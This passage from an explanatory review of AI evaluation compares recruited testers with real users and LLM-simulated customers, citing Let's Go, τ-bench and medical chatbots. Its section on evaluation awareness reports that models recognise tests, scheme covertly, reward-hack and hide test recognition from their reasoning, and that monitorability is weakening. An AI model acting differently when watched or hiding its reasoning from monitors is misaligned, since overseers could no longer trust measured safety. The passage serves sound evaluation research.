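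A person can also notice a fault that nobody has written a test for. In April 2025, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt a new version of ChatGPT was behaving slightly oddly, although its test scores looked good. A complaint like this is worth investigating even if only one employee makes it. Silence from employees is much weaker evidence that a system has no faults, because they may all lack the trait or habit that brings a fault out.

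### Laboratory callers and bus passengers

Some of the most direct comparisons of recruited and real users come from Let's Go, a telephone service that started in 2005. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it to tell callers when buses ran in Pittsburgh. It asked callers where they were leaving from, where they were going and when, then searched the timetable. The transport authority redirected passengers to Let's Go at night and at weekends, when its own telephone line had no staff. The system was far more limited than a current assistant and often misheard callers, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a modern product would do.

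Ai, Raux and colleagues (2007), in *Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users*, recruited 39 native English speakers from the University of Pittsburgh. Each came to a laboratory, practised for two minutes and then called Let's Go from a landline to complete three tasks, such as finding a bus that would reach the city centre before 7 p.m. They received the same payment whether they succeeded or not. Recruiting students or colleagues was normal practice at the time. Most of the 15 earlier studies that the researchers reviewed had done so, and only one had hired a market research company to find likely users.

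The researchers compared 102 laboratory calls with 200 calls from the public over four days. The system completed the task in 80.7% of the laboratory calls and 67% of the public calls. Allowing for chance, the true gap could be from about 4 to 24 points, and this range could be somewhat wider because each participant made several calls. The laboratory score was higher even though one of the three tasks required a change of buses, which the system could not plan. The researchers estimated completion automatically and counted a call as complete if the system had collected enough information to search the timetable and had told the caller the result. A call could still count if the system misheard the destination and read out the wrong bus.

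The laboratory participants seem to have been more patient than the passengers. Their calls were longer and had more turns, with more words in each turn. Passengers interrupted the system, asked for help and used the telephone keypad more often. Participants also spoke faster, perhaps because they were in a quiet room and weren't worried about missing a bus.

Passengers ask for help and interrupt more often than laboratory participants, so Ai and colleagues recommend shorter help messages for passengers, who would then hear the important part before they cut in. Laboratory participants could have handled longer messages with more information, so a developer who adjusted the messages to suit them would have made the messages worse for passengers.

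The two groups hardly differed on other measures. The researchers found no significant difference in how often callers supplied information, or in how often the system requested or confirmed it. The system's speech recogniser, which turns sound into words, rejected a similar share of turns from both groups and gave its results similar confidence scores. But those figures came from the recogniser itself, so the researchers thought it too early to conclude that it recognised both groups' speech equally well.

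The comparison can't show how much of the 13.7-point gap came from knowledge, motive or circumstances, because all three differed at once. Most passengers began with a bus route number, and many already knew their route and only wanted the time. Participants often began with a place, probably because their instructions gave them a starting point and a destination. Passengers needed a bus, while participants were paid regardless of the result. The recogniser picked up only background noise in 20% of passengers' opening turns, compared with 2% of participants'. Recruiting a better cross-section of Pittsburgh's residents might have reduced the differences in knowledge, but participants would still have been paid to call from a quiet room.

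### Speech researchers and a reversed ranking

The Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010, which used the same Pittsburgh bus service, shows that testing on experts can produce the wrong ranking of competing systems as well as the wrong scores. Black, Burger and colleagues report in *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* that four teams each provided a system. Speech researchers from the participating teams tried the systems first, using scenarios presented mainly in pictures to avoid suggesting what to say. The organisers dropped one system, which had connection problems and a low completion rate, and opened the other three to passengers in July and August.

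Each of the three systems answered calls for 14 days, divided into two-day periods that gave them all the same mix of weekdays and weekends. The organisers checked by hand whether each call had ended in a correct answer. They also transcribed what callers said and calculated the word error rate, the number of words the recogniser got wrong, missed or added as a percentage of the words spoken.

| | Correct answers, researchers | Correct answers, passengers | Word error rate, researchers | Word error rate, passengers |
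|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 1 | 64.9% | 60.3% | 38.4% | 43.8% |
| System 3 | 89.4% | 64.6% | 27.9% | 42.5% |
| System 4 | 74.6% | 71.9% | 27.5% | 35.7% |

System 3 did best with the researchers but fell by almost 25 points with passengers, and System 4 overtook it. The researchers made only 75 calls to System 3 and 83 to System 4, so chance could have had a large effect on the first result. Based on the published standard errors, System 3's 14.8-point lead with researchers could have been as small as 3 points or as large as 27. System 4's 7.3-point lead with passengers is based on larger samples, of 430 and 670 calls, and has a range of about 2 to 13 points. Chance alone therefore probably does not explain the reversal, though it may have exaggerated it. The samples are also too small to show whether System 4 held up well with passengers or fell by as much as 13 points.

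Speech recognition errors probably explain much of the change. All three systems were less likely to succeed when they misrecognized more words. The two leading systems had almost the same error rate with researchers, but with passengers, System 3's rose by 14.6 points and System 4's by 8.2. Because these figures are based on human transcripts, they also help with the question Ai and colleagues left open, by showing that recognition was worse with the public, at least for these systems.

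Black and colleagues suggest that System 4 performed better because it asked for one piece of information at a time, which led passengers to give short, predictable answers. System 3 gave callers less direction, which may not have mattered when the callers were speech researchers. Most of them knew less about Pittsburgh than the passengers did, but they knew a great deal about how to talk to a machine and could have spoken in much the same way however the system worded its questions.

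The researchers' calls also did not reveal a common error. In their 75 calls, System 3 never wrongly said that it had no information about a bus or that no bus was running, so the rule of three would put the rate of this error below about 4%. With passengers, System 3 made the error in about 18% of calls. Passengers' calls also ended without an answer more often than researchers' calls (14.0% compared with 1.3%), although a few of those passengers may have hung up because their bus had arrived.

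### Paid participants and current chat systems

An assistant that receives typed messages can't mishear them, which removes one of the main causes of failure in Pittsburgh. Paid and real users still have different motives, though few studies directly compare them on the same current assistant. *Beyond Turing* (2019) observed that workers are paid for finishing a task and respond very differently from real users. It also suggested that a paid worker could become a real user by finding the system useful and returning without pay. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (2022), which recruited workers through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, likewise warned that its findings might not apply to actual users, whose incentives differ.

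Payment doesn't guarantee that people will take part properly. For *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025), researchers advertised on Meta's social networks and offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot about a political question. In 59% of the conversations, the person typed nothing, and only 102 conversations contained a message from a participant. *Understand User Opinions of Large Language Models* (2025) collected 1,989 sessions through Mechanical Turk and kept 1,206 after filtering. According to the paper, the opinions represent only that group of workers. Filtering makes sense in a study of opinions, but the shop's assistant will have to handle customers who type nonsense or stop replying.

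Some researchers have recruited people without paying them. For *Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (2022), researchers spent $2,500 on Facebook advertisements and obtained 4,651 conversations with 11 chatbots. The participants took part by choice, although people who click on an advertisement for a chatbot may not be typical either. An open system also attracts people whom a tester would never recruit. When Meta released its chatbot BlenderBot 3 to the public, crowd workers rated a sample of users' messages and judged 31% of the messages bad. *BlenderBot 3* (2022) also identifies a set of "troll" users who repeatedly sent toxic messages. Paid participants have a good reason not to do this, because they could lose their fee.

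Strong emotions are also difficult to reproduce. In *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), online participants acted out health problems in conversations with language models. The paper acknowledges that the stakes were lower than in real use and that participants may have reacted less emotionally. A model could seem sensitive enough in such a test and still handle a frightened patient badly.

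Google has tested its medical chatbot AMIE with both patient actors and real patients. In a pilot for *Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (2026), actors consulted AMIE and primary care doctors by video. An automated grader gave AMIE 97.5% for clinical reasoning and diagnosis and the doctors 76.2%. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) tested AMIE on patients with urgent concerns at a primary care clinic. There, AMIE and the doctors produced diagnoses and treatment plans of similar overall quality. The studies differed in other ways too, so they don't show whether using actors inflated AMIE's advantage. In the clinic, for example, AMIE communicated only by text and could not see the patients' medical records.

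### Role-play as a human baseline

Researchers often test whether simulated users behave like people by comparing them with paid role-playing participants, such as those Zhou and colleagues recruited through Prolific. These researchers call the participants' results a human baseline. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) collected conversations from people and simulated users in almost identical settings for such a comparison. But the paid participants are also a test population, and they differ from real users in knowledge, motive and circumstances, as the callers in the Pittsburgh laboratory did.

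The instructions make some of these differences larger. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) adapted tasks from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, for human participants. The original scripts addressed a program and might tell it to be mysterious and reveal little. The researchers turned each script into a short briefing with numbered goals, facts about the customer and menus of flashcards. Participants held conversations of about five minutes each in a session of about an hour. A real customer with a missing parcel has no such list of goals and may not know which facts matter.

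The total error of a simulated user has two parts:

true rate − simulated rate = (true rate − role-play rate) + (role-play rate − simulated rate)

A comparison with role-playing participants measures only the second part. If a program had imitated the Pittsburgh laboratory callers perfectly, the second part would have been zero, but the program would still have given a completion rate of 80.7%, compared with the public's 67%. A less patient program might have differed more from the participants but come closer to the passengers. Participants can also do the minimum needed to finish, which affected the human results in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task* (2026).

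Recorded conversations avoid the problem of role-play. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) takes its human data from WildChat, whose users had their own goals. But researchers reading the transcripts may have to guess whether those users got what they wanted.

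## How written test prompts differ from what users type

Someone who writes a test question usually knows the answer, and tends to include whatever the answer requires. To test a shop's assistant, a developer might write, "Order 48213 was due on 3 March and has not arrived. Can I have a refund?" A customer with the same problem might type "still no parcel??" The assistant can answer the developer after one lookup. To help the customer, it has to work out which order she means or ask her, and she hasn't said whether she wants a refund.

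If the shop sorts requests by completeness as well as by topic, it can treat the gap between these two messages as a composition difference. Suppose the assistant handles 96% of complete requests properly and 78% of incomplete ones. On a list where 10% of requests are incomplete, it would score 94.2%. If half of what customers send is incomplete, its true success rate is 87%. The shop could correct the score using its old support emails, which show how often customers leave things out, but only if its list contains enough incomplete requests to measure the 78%.

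### Details that users leave out

Test prompts can omit this kind of vagueness even when real people wrote them. *SWE-bench* (2023) introduced a benchmark of 2,294 problems that people had reported in 12 software projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. The paper contrasted these problems with the "contrived" ones in earlier benchmarks. A model receives the report and the project's whole codebase, which is far more context than most test prompts provide, and has to write a repair. A program then checks that certain tests that failed before the repair now pass and that others still pass. The repairs the projects accepted changed 32.8 lines on average.

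However, people write GitHub reports for other programmers, often strangers, who need to know what went wrong and how to reproduce it. A developer with the file already open might just tell a coding assistant that "the date filter is broken again". A later version of the benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, is even tidier. According to *UTBoost* (2025), OpenAI had 93 professional developers check that the problems had fair tests and well-specified descriptions, and kept 500 of them.

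SWE-bench Verified was checked for unclear reports because a sensible solution can fail the tests if the report doesn't make clear what the repair should do. But users will still send a coding assistant unclear requests after its release, and a high score on this benchmark is weak evidence that it will guess correctly or ask when it should. Automatic scoring also influences which requests get into a benchmark, because it works best for tasks with one checkable result. AIME, an American mathematics competition that developers often use as a test, is easy to mark because every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. A request for help with a letter to a landlord usually has no single correct answer, so it is harder to score this way.

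A written list is also likely to have more standard spelling and grammar than users' messages. If the shop translates its English questions into Spanish, the test will include Spanish, but the topics will be ones an English-speaking developer thought of, and the sentences will be a translator's careful ones. A customer in Texas may switch between the two languages halfway through a message. Others will call a garment by a regional name that isn't in the catalogue, or dictate the message to a phone that transcribes it incorrectly.

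Customers may also attach a photograph of a torn sleeve or paste in a courier's email, with the question near the bottom. Even a large sample of real use can miss such material. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations for OpenAI's deployment simulation paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, but had to leave out those with file attachments for technical reasons. They also left out conversations from employees, business accounts and OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Their sample therefore represents consumers' typed conversations better than it represents all use of OpenAI's models.

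### Rewriting a request without changing the task

When a model scores differently on written test prompts and real ones, the scores alone don't show which difference between the prompts is responsible, because topic, length and tone all vary together. Researchers can isolate the effect of wording by rewriting each request while keeping the task the same.

*The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) tests how rewording medical cases affects the treatment choices of language models and human experts. The cases range from formal clinical summaries to informal patient messages. The researchers instructed a small language model, Llama-3-8B, to rewrite them by making the patient sound more unsure or more expressive, or by swapping or removing signs of gender and changing nothing else. The dataset has 800 clinical contexts, each with three yes-or-no questions about treatment. Four language models answered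 every question three times, giving 28,800 answers, and human experts gave another 7,200. Changes to gender and style affected the models' choices more than the experts', while changes to format, such as turning a case into a summary, affected the experts' choices more.

The human answers matter because a change in tone can alter what a doctor ought to do. If a patient seems unsure whether she took her tablets, it may be right to ask her to come in. A model that changes its advice may therefore not be wrong, particularly if experts change theirs too. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) takes the comparison further by scoring five models and a group of physicians for accuracy on the same rewritten cases. It scores three decisions separately, including whether the patient needs a visit. An average of the three could hide that a model sends too many people to the clinic and orders too few tests.

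Colourful messages written by Llama-3-8B may be quite different from what expressive patients write. The model can also accidentally drop a symptom when rewriting a message, which changes the task as well as the wording. The results show that wording can affect a medical model's advice, but the size of the effect in a clinic depends on how its patients write.

The shop could run a similar experiment. Suppose it takes 200 requests from its list and adds typing errors and an angry tone to each, keeping the order number and the problem. The assistant answers 180 of the originals correctly and 166 of the rewrites, a fall from 90% to 83%. Comparing each rewrite with its original shows that 20 answers went from right to wrong and six from wrong to right. Allowing for chance, the true fall is between about 2 and 12 percentage points. The same scores on two unrelated sets of 200 requests would have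 given a wider range, from about 0 to 14 points.

Some answers would change even if the shop sent identical text twice, which is a reason to run every version several times, as in MedPerturb. The shop also needs to know what share of customers write like this. If 30% do, a 7-point fall on their messages lowers the overall score by 2.1 points.

Removing information is a different kind of change because it can alter what counts as a good reply. When the shop deletes the order number from a request, the best reply is to ask for it. A grader that still checks for a delivery date will mark that reply as a failure. The same problem arises when someone shortens a GitHub report to a one-line request, because the benchmark's tests still check for details it omits. A lower score might then mean that the model understood the request less well, or that nobody could have passed the tests from that request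 alone. To find out which, a tester can ask experienced people to attempt the shortened tasks or let the model ask for the missing details.

### Three measures of evaluation awareness

A second drawback of written prompts is that a model may recognise them as tests. The term "evaluation awareness" covers three separate claims that people often conflate: that a model can tell a test from real use, that it mentions the test in its reasoning, and that it behaves differently because it has recognised the test. Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the others.

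Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in three ways, using GPT-5.2 for all the conversations. To measure detection, they gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 a full conversation and asked whether it came from real use or an evaluation. The other two measures each used a monitoring model to read GPT-5.2's chain of thought, the text it writes before answering. One monitor looked for explicit reasoning that the conversation was an alignment evaluation, a test of whether the model behaves as its developers intend. The other looked for metagaming, reasoning about how somebody will oversee or judge the work.

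One study compared about 300,000 real conversations with six groups of traditional tests. The comparison also included replayed conversations, in which GPT-5.2 wrote a new reply to a recorded conversation prefix.

| | Detector labels it a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment evaluation | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
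| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |

The scheming tests check whether a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, and the reward-hacking tests check whether it satisfies a scoring rule without doing the job properly. The last four groups measure skill. Two of them, OpenAI-Proof QA and MonorepoBench, are private, so familiarity with published questions can't explain why the detector recognised them.

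The detector's reasoning referred to obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions and requests to put the answer in a file called solution.py. That may be why even SWE-bench did no better than the rest, since its GitHub reports are genuine but the instructions around them can still be plainly written by a tester.

The comparison probably exaggerates how easily the detector could separate coding tests from real coding work, because the sample of real conversations excluded Codex, where people give a model a codebase and ask for repairs. The 5.38% therefore doesn't show how often the detector would mistake a real Codex session for SWE-bench. Running the detector on both Codex sessions and SWE-bench tasks could measure this.

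Real users also sometimes write like testers. Many of the ordinary conversations that the detector mislabelled as tests came from people informally trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. Such mistakes matter when tests are rare. If one conversation in 1,000 were a test, a detector with these error rates would label about 55 of every 1,000 as tests, and only one of those would actually be a test.

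The zeros in the table are also easy to misread, because the monitor searched for the idea of an alignment evaluation, which a model would have little reason to think about during a mathematics exam. GPT-5.2 could have recognised an AIME problem, and even named the competition, without adding to that column.

### Recognising the format or the situation

The detector was prompted to judge whether the conversation was a test, and it could read the whole conversation. A model answering a user's prompt may not make that judgment at all. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that some ways of measuring awareness don't show whether a model recognised the test while it was answering the original prompt.

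Researchers also look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test. They train a probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activity to separate test prompts from ordinary ones. But if the test prompts in the training data are mostly multiple-choice questions, the probe may learn to detect that format instead. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) checked this by rewriting ordinary requests in the format of a benchmark. A standard probe labelled 94.5% of them as evaluations.

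The researchers then trained a second probe on examples in which format no longer indicated whether a prompt was a test. It mislabelled only 7.2% of the reformatted requests and recognised every test prompt written in a casual style, so the model's internal activity evidently carried some information about the situation as well as the format. Yet neither probe labelled the prompts of AdvBench and HarmBench, two well-known sets of harmful requests, as evaluations, which suggests that a probe that separates one collection of tests from ordinary requests may not work on another.

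*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) used a similar design on a larger scale, crossing two styles (benchmark and casual) with two situations (evaluation and deployment) in tests of more than 30 open models. The large sample was meant to show whether sensitivity to format was general or limited to a few models.

Larger models seem to rely less on format to recognize a test. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) sorted the clues in models' reasoning into three kinds: the rigid form of a question, memory of a particular benchmark, and context suggesting that somebody is checking what the model can do. The shift from format to context makes the problem harder to fix. A developer can remove the answer options and add spelling mistakes in an afternoon, but making a strange request plausible takes much more work.

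Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, tried to separate the signs of a test in a task from those in its surroundings. They took summaries of real tasks that their own staff had given to Claude Code and ran them in a simulated AI company that UK AISI had built, where a model works as a coding agent. If a model still recognises a test when the task is real, the surroundings are a likely cause. But the summaries remove the staff's own wording, so the method can't show how much a hasty or misspelled request adds to realism.

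### What models write about being tested

The same institute's tests show why whether a model recognizes a test should be measured separately from whether it mentions one. An early version of Claude Opus 4.5 said less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5 that it might be in a test, but both could distinguish tests from real use when the researchers asked them to.

More recent models can raise the possibility of being tested in almost every run. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of runs of one test. That is far higher than GPT-5.2's 26.8% on scheming tests, but both the tests and the models differed. A model can also consider the possibility without concluding that it is being tested. A careful agent might raise the question, decide that the customer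 could be real and carry on.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open models it examined almost never mentioned being tested in scenarios where an agent could misbehave. Among the models that did suspect a test, suspicion depended more on how plausible the task was than on how realistic the surrounding scenario was. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated the awareness, even in capable models. Testers' own instructions may therefore cause some of the suspicion they record.

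Training can also change the rate. In the November 2025 talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) gave figures of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for experimental models after further training by trial and error. Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception.

A model can recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. The *Model Organism* paper demonstrates this with a model that researchers deliberately trained to add a marker to its output when it recognised a test and to leave the subject out of its reasoning. This doesn't show that ordinary training produces such a model, but a tester can't assume that a model mistook a test for real use just because its reasoning doesn't mention testing. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on UK AISI's December findings, conclude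 that many of the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving agent are weakening.

### Whether suspicion changes behaviour

Models often behave more safely in runs where they mention being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies that link such mentions to more refusals and inflated safety scores. The request itself could cause both the mention and the safer behavior. For example, a request for a nerve-gas recipe written as a neatly numbered list looks like a test, and the assistant should refuse it either way.

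To test whether a model's suspicion that it is being evaluated changes its behaviour, researchers vary the suspicion and keep the request the same. Schoen and colleagues (2025) added or removed a model's reasoning about being evaluated and counted how often it took covert actions, meaning actions hidden from its overseers. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers added this reasoning and more common when they removed it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) notes that some of the improvement measured in that study, which had trained models not to scheme, may have come from the models recognising the tests. It also reports that Aranguri and Bloom (2026) found a causal effect on refusals by one model, Kimi K2.5, on one set of safety prompts, FORTRESS.

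Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) found much smaller effects across eight open reasoning models. They used four sets of 500 questions, on safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and politics. In one experiment, they inserted a sentence about being tested a third of the way through the model's reasoning and let it continue. For comparison, they inserted a similar reflective sentence that had nothing to do with tests. The answers hardly changed. They also ran each question ten times and compared the runs in which the model mentioned a test with those in which it didn't. The answers differed by at most 3.7 percentage points.

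The effect depended on where the sentence appeared, though. At the very beginning of the reasoning, it moved political answers towards neutrality by 11.3 points. The researchers suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so a later sentence comes too late to affect the answer. Removing suspicion was also difficult, because the models often wrote it again when they resumed. If a model still suspects a test after someone deletes the words saying so, comparing answers with and without those words will underestimate the effect of suspicion.

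These results can all be right, because they come from different models and different behaviors, such as covert actions by an agent and answers to political questions. An average can also hide opposite effects. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* grouped Qwen3-32B's suspicions of being tested by the purpose its reasoning gave for the test. On FORTRESS, the model complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its ability to follow instructions than when it described a test of its limits. Counting both as "awareness" would partly cancel out this difference.

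Other experiments do not rely on the models' written reasoning. *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?* located internal activity related to test awareness, then strengthened or weakened it. This significantly changed safety behaviour, but the effect varied between models. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* describes an experiment in which researchers trained models on invented documents about how evaluations work. The models then scored as safer on benchmarks without mentioning tests.

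Published scores for evaluation awareness don't always measure the same thing. The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports a comparison by Neo Research in which Kimi K2.6 scored 60%, GLM 5.1 39% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 17%. Neo Research counted only cases in which a model both recognised the test and adjusted its response. These scores are therefore not comparable with the 96% for Mythos 5.2, which includes any case in which the model considered that it might be in a test.

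Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 also tried to determine whether the model's awareness of being tested affected its behaviour. An investigator examined readouts of the model's internal activity, and a judge rated whether this awareness had influenced a substantive choice. The judge found that it had in 43% of the audit's transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objected that the company had given little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

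A tester needs that estimate to correct a measured failure rate. Suppose a model fails 2% of the time when it doesn't suspect a test and 1% of the time when it does, and that it never suspects one in ordinary use. If it suspected a test in 96% of runs, the measured failure rate would be 1.04%, about half the true rate. If it suspected one in only 1.2% of runs, the measured rate would be 1.99%. If suspicion had no effect on behaviour, it would not bias the measured rate, even at 96% of runs.

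Testers sometimes decide that they can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Apollo Research saw so much of this awareness in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 that it did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

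## How language models playing users differ from people

A language model playing a customer works from private instructions that describe the customer's goal, what the customer knows and sometimes a personality. The assistant never sees these instructions, so it has to learn what the customer wants from the customer's messages and by asking questions.

### One customer, step by step

The customer-service benchmark τ-bench covers an airline and an online shop. In one airline task, a language model plays a customer with the username mia_li_2017. She wants to change her latest reservation to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles on the same day. If the airline doesn't allow this, she wants the agent to cancel the reservation and make a new one. The model also has to be concise.

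The agent starts with the airline's policy, which forbids changes to basic economy tickets, but has no information about the customer's plans. The simulated user sends the first message. The agent can look up the reservation before replying. The simulated user then reads the conversation so far and writes the next message. If the ticket is basic economy, the agent should refuse the change, and the simulated user should then ask for a cancellation and a new booking.

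The simulated user ends the conversation by writing a marker. Some models rarely do this, so testers often also set a maximum number of turns. A program then gives the agent a score of 1 if the final database matches the expected one and 0 if it doesn't, so an agent that irritates the customer but makes the right booking still scores 1.

The simulated user's mistakes can also affect the agent's score. If the model playing Mia Li asked for San Diego, the agent could follow every instruction and still fail. The paper introducing τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, reports errors by the simulated user in 40% of shop conversations and 47% of airline conversations. Most were harmless, but 12% of shop conversations and 13% of airline conversations contained an error that prevented the agent from completing the task. The error rate was only 16% in a new telephone-support domain, which allows the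 user fewer actions.

### Replacing the simulator with 451 people

To measure how simulated users differ from people, Zhou and colleagues had the 451 Prolific participants described earlier play the customer in τ-bench. Each of the three groups did all 165 airline and shop tasks, which made 495 conversations in total. Zhou and colleagues also had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks: 18 commercial models, nine open ones and four that other researchers had trained to imitate users or human conversation. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so apart from chance, any difference in the results comes from the user's side.

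The researchers summarised the comparison in a User-Sim Index (USI), which runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores:

USI = (D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + 100 × (1 − ECE) + Eval) / 6

D1 covers communication style, such as message length and politeness. D2 covers how much information the user gives and how early. D3 covers questions and expressions of doubt or certainty, and D4 covers reactions to errors, such as anger or a change of plan. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people on tasks of similar difficulty. Eval measures how closely the simulated user's ratings of the agent match people's.

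Each of the four behaviour scores averages several measurements. The score for one measurement is 200 × min(M, H) / (M + H), where M is the simulator's figure and H is the figure for people. For example, 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns contained three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's, which gives a score of about 7. GPT-4o used a polite expression such as "please" or "thanks" in 49.0% of its turns, compared with 15.3% of people's, which gives a score of about 48. A simulator that is twice as polite as people gets the same score as one that is half as polite.

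| | Style (D1) | Information (D2) | Clarification (D3) | Reactions (D4) | 100 × (1 − ECE) | Ratings (Eval) | USI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 97.4 | 92.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 74.3 | 76.0 |
| GPT-4o | 31.5 | 84.4 | 74.6 | 72.4 | 90.4 | 73.7 | 71.2 |
| UserLM-8B | 30.8 | 50.8 | 56.8 | 80.0 | 86.0 | 67.4 | 62.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.1 | 67.1 | 48.9 | 45.3 | 89.9 | 75.1 | 61.7 |

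People scored 92.7 rather than 100 because the three groups of participants differed somewhat from each other. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. Nearly two thirds of this 16.7-point gap comes from the simulated user's writing style (about 7 points) and its ratings of the agent (almost 4).

More capable models did not reliably make better simulated users. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, far above the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 66.0, compared with 59.2 for Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's models did improve, from 62.1 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 73.5 for GPT-5.1. The ranking stayed much the same when the researchers retested five of the simulators with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent.

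### Terse people and talkative simulators

In one shop task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number, a participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent couldn't find the account and had to ask again. The participant was also unsure later, when the agent asked which order the purifier belonged to. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered the first request in full sentences and added that it didn't remember the order number. It then confirmed the item, the order and a refund through PayPal in a single message. GPT-4o needed three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

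People and GPT-4o, which was playing the user, also reacted differently to errors. In an airline task, the agent brought up a reservation for the wrong trip. The human participant refused to confirm any changes and twice wrote "Wrong reservation". GPT-4o apologised for being unsure which reservation was right and told the agent to add three bags to the wrong one. Across all tasks, GPT-4o changed its plan or proposed an alternative in 19.1% of turns, compared with 8.4% for people. Simulators also generally used less accusatory language than people did.

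GPT-4o also sounded unsure more often than people did, in 14.6% of turns compared with 7.3%. While trying to find an account, it wrote that it was crossing its fingers and might be cursed with bad luck. The task's instructions may partly explain this, because many τ-bench scripts describe the customer's mood as well as the goal.

The researchers detected all these behaviours by searching for words and patterns. The measure of reactions to errors covers every turn, whether or not the agent had just made a mistake, so it can't show that a particular error made someone angry. The researchers checked the formality result with a separate classifier, which labelled 70% of the default simulator's turns and 52% of people's turns as formal.

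The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. With 495 conversations in each group, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 points between two such rates, although the highest rate among many simulators was probably due partly to luck. The simulators' habits may have made the agent's job easier, since an agent that receives the order number early has fewer chances to look up the wrong order. But Zhou and colleagues did not vary one habit at a time, so they can't show which habit helped most.

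The gap might have been larger with an airline's actual customers. The participants were playing a role, and Zhou and colleagues kept only the conversations in which GPT-5 judged that the participant had followed the instructions and answered the survey thoughtfully. Careless or confused people were probably rarer in the study than they are among customers. In a trial of the screening on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 9 of the 11 that a researcher had failed, but also 6 of the 40 that the researcher had passed.

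### Generous ratings and a strict score

After each conversation, both the participants and the simulated users rated the agent. Zhou and colleagues looked closely at GPT-5.1, whose ratings matched people's about as well as the average simulator's. It rated the agent's overall performance higher than people did, by 18% of the scale. The difference was 55% of the scale on whether the agent seemed human, a question with only three possible answers. GPT-5.1 also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but it was slightly less likely than people to rate the task as complete. A shop that used these ratings to predict how many customers would come back would probably overestimate the number.

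Participants' judgments also differed from τ-bench's automatic score, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Participants considered 70.6% of the conversations that scored 0 successful, and 33% of those that scored 1 unsuccessful or only partly successful. They were therefore at least as likely to report success after a failing score as after a passing one. Their ratings of efficiency, human-likeness and overall quality were also almost the same for both scores.

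Either measure can be wrong. A customer may believe an agent that falsely claims to have changed a booking, while the program may reject a solution that suits the customer but differs from the expected one. The automatic score also doesn't distinguish between completing a task and correctly refusing a request that the policy forbids, and some τ-bench tasks contain errors. The agent's success rates of 63.6% and 77.8% describe how often it left the database in the expected state, not how often it satisfied the customer.

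### Does assistant training make a model too cooperative?

After a language model learns to continue text, developers train it further to be a helpful assistant. This training rewards thorough, well-organised and accommodating answers, which could explain why a model playing a customer writes in full sentences and tolerates mistakes. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) tested how well such models stay in the role of a user in *Flipping the Dialogue*.

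In one test, GPT-4o plays a user who asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it doesn't know and asks the user for the answer. A user who needed help would have no answer to give, but GPT-4o avoided answering only 39% of the time. In another test, the assistant suggests discussing something else, and GPT-4o kept to its original question 71% of the time. It also almost never ended a conversation at the point where the real user had stopped.

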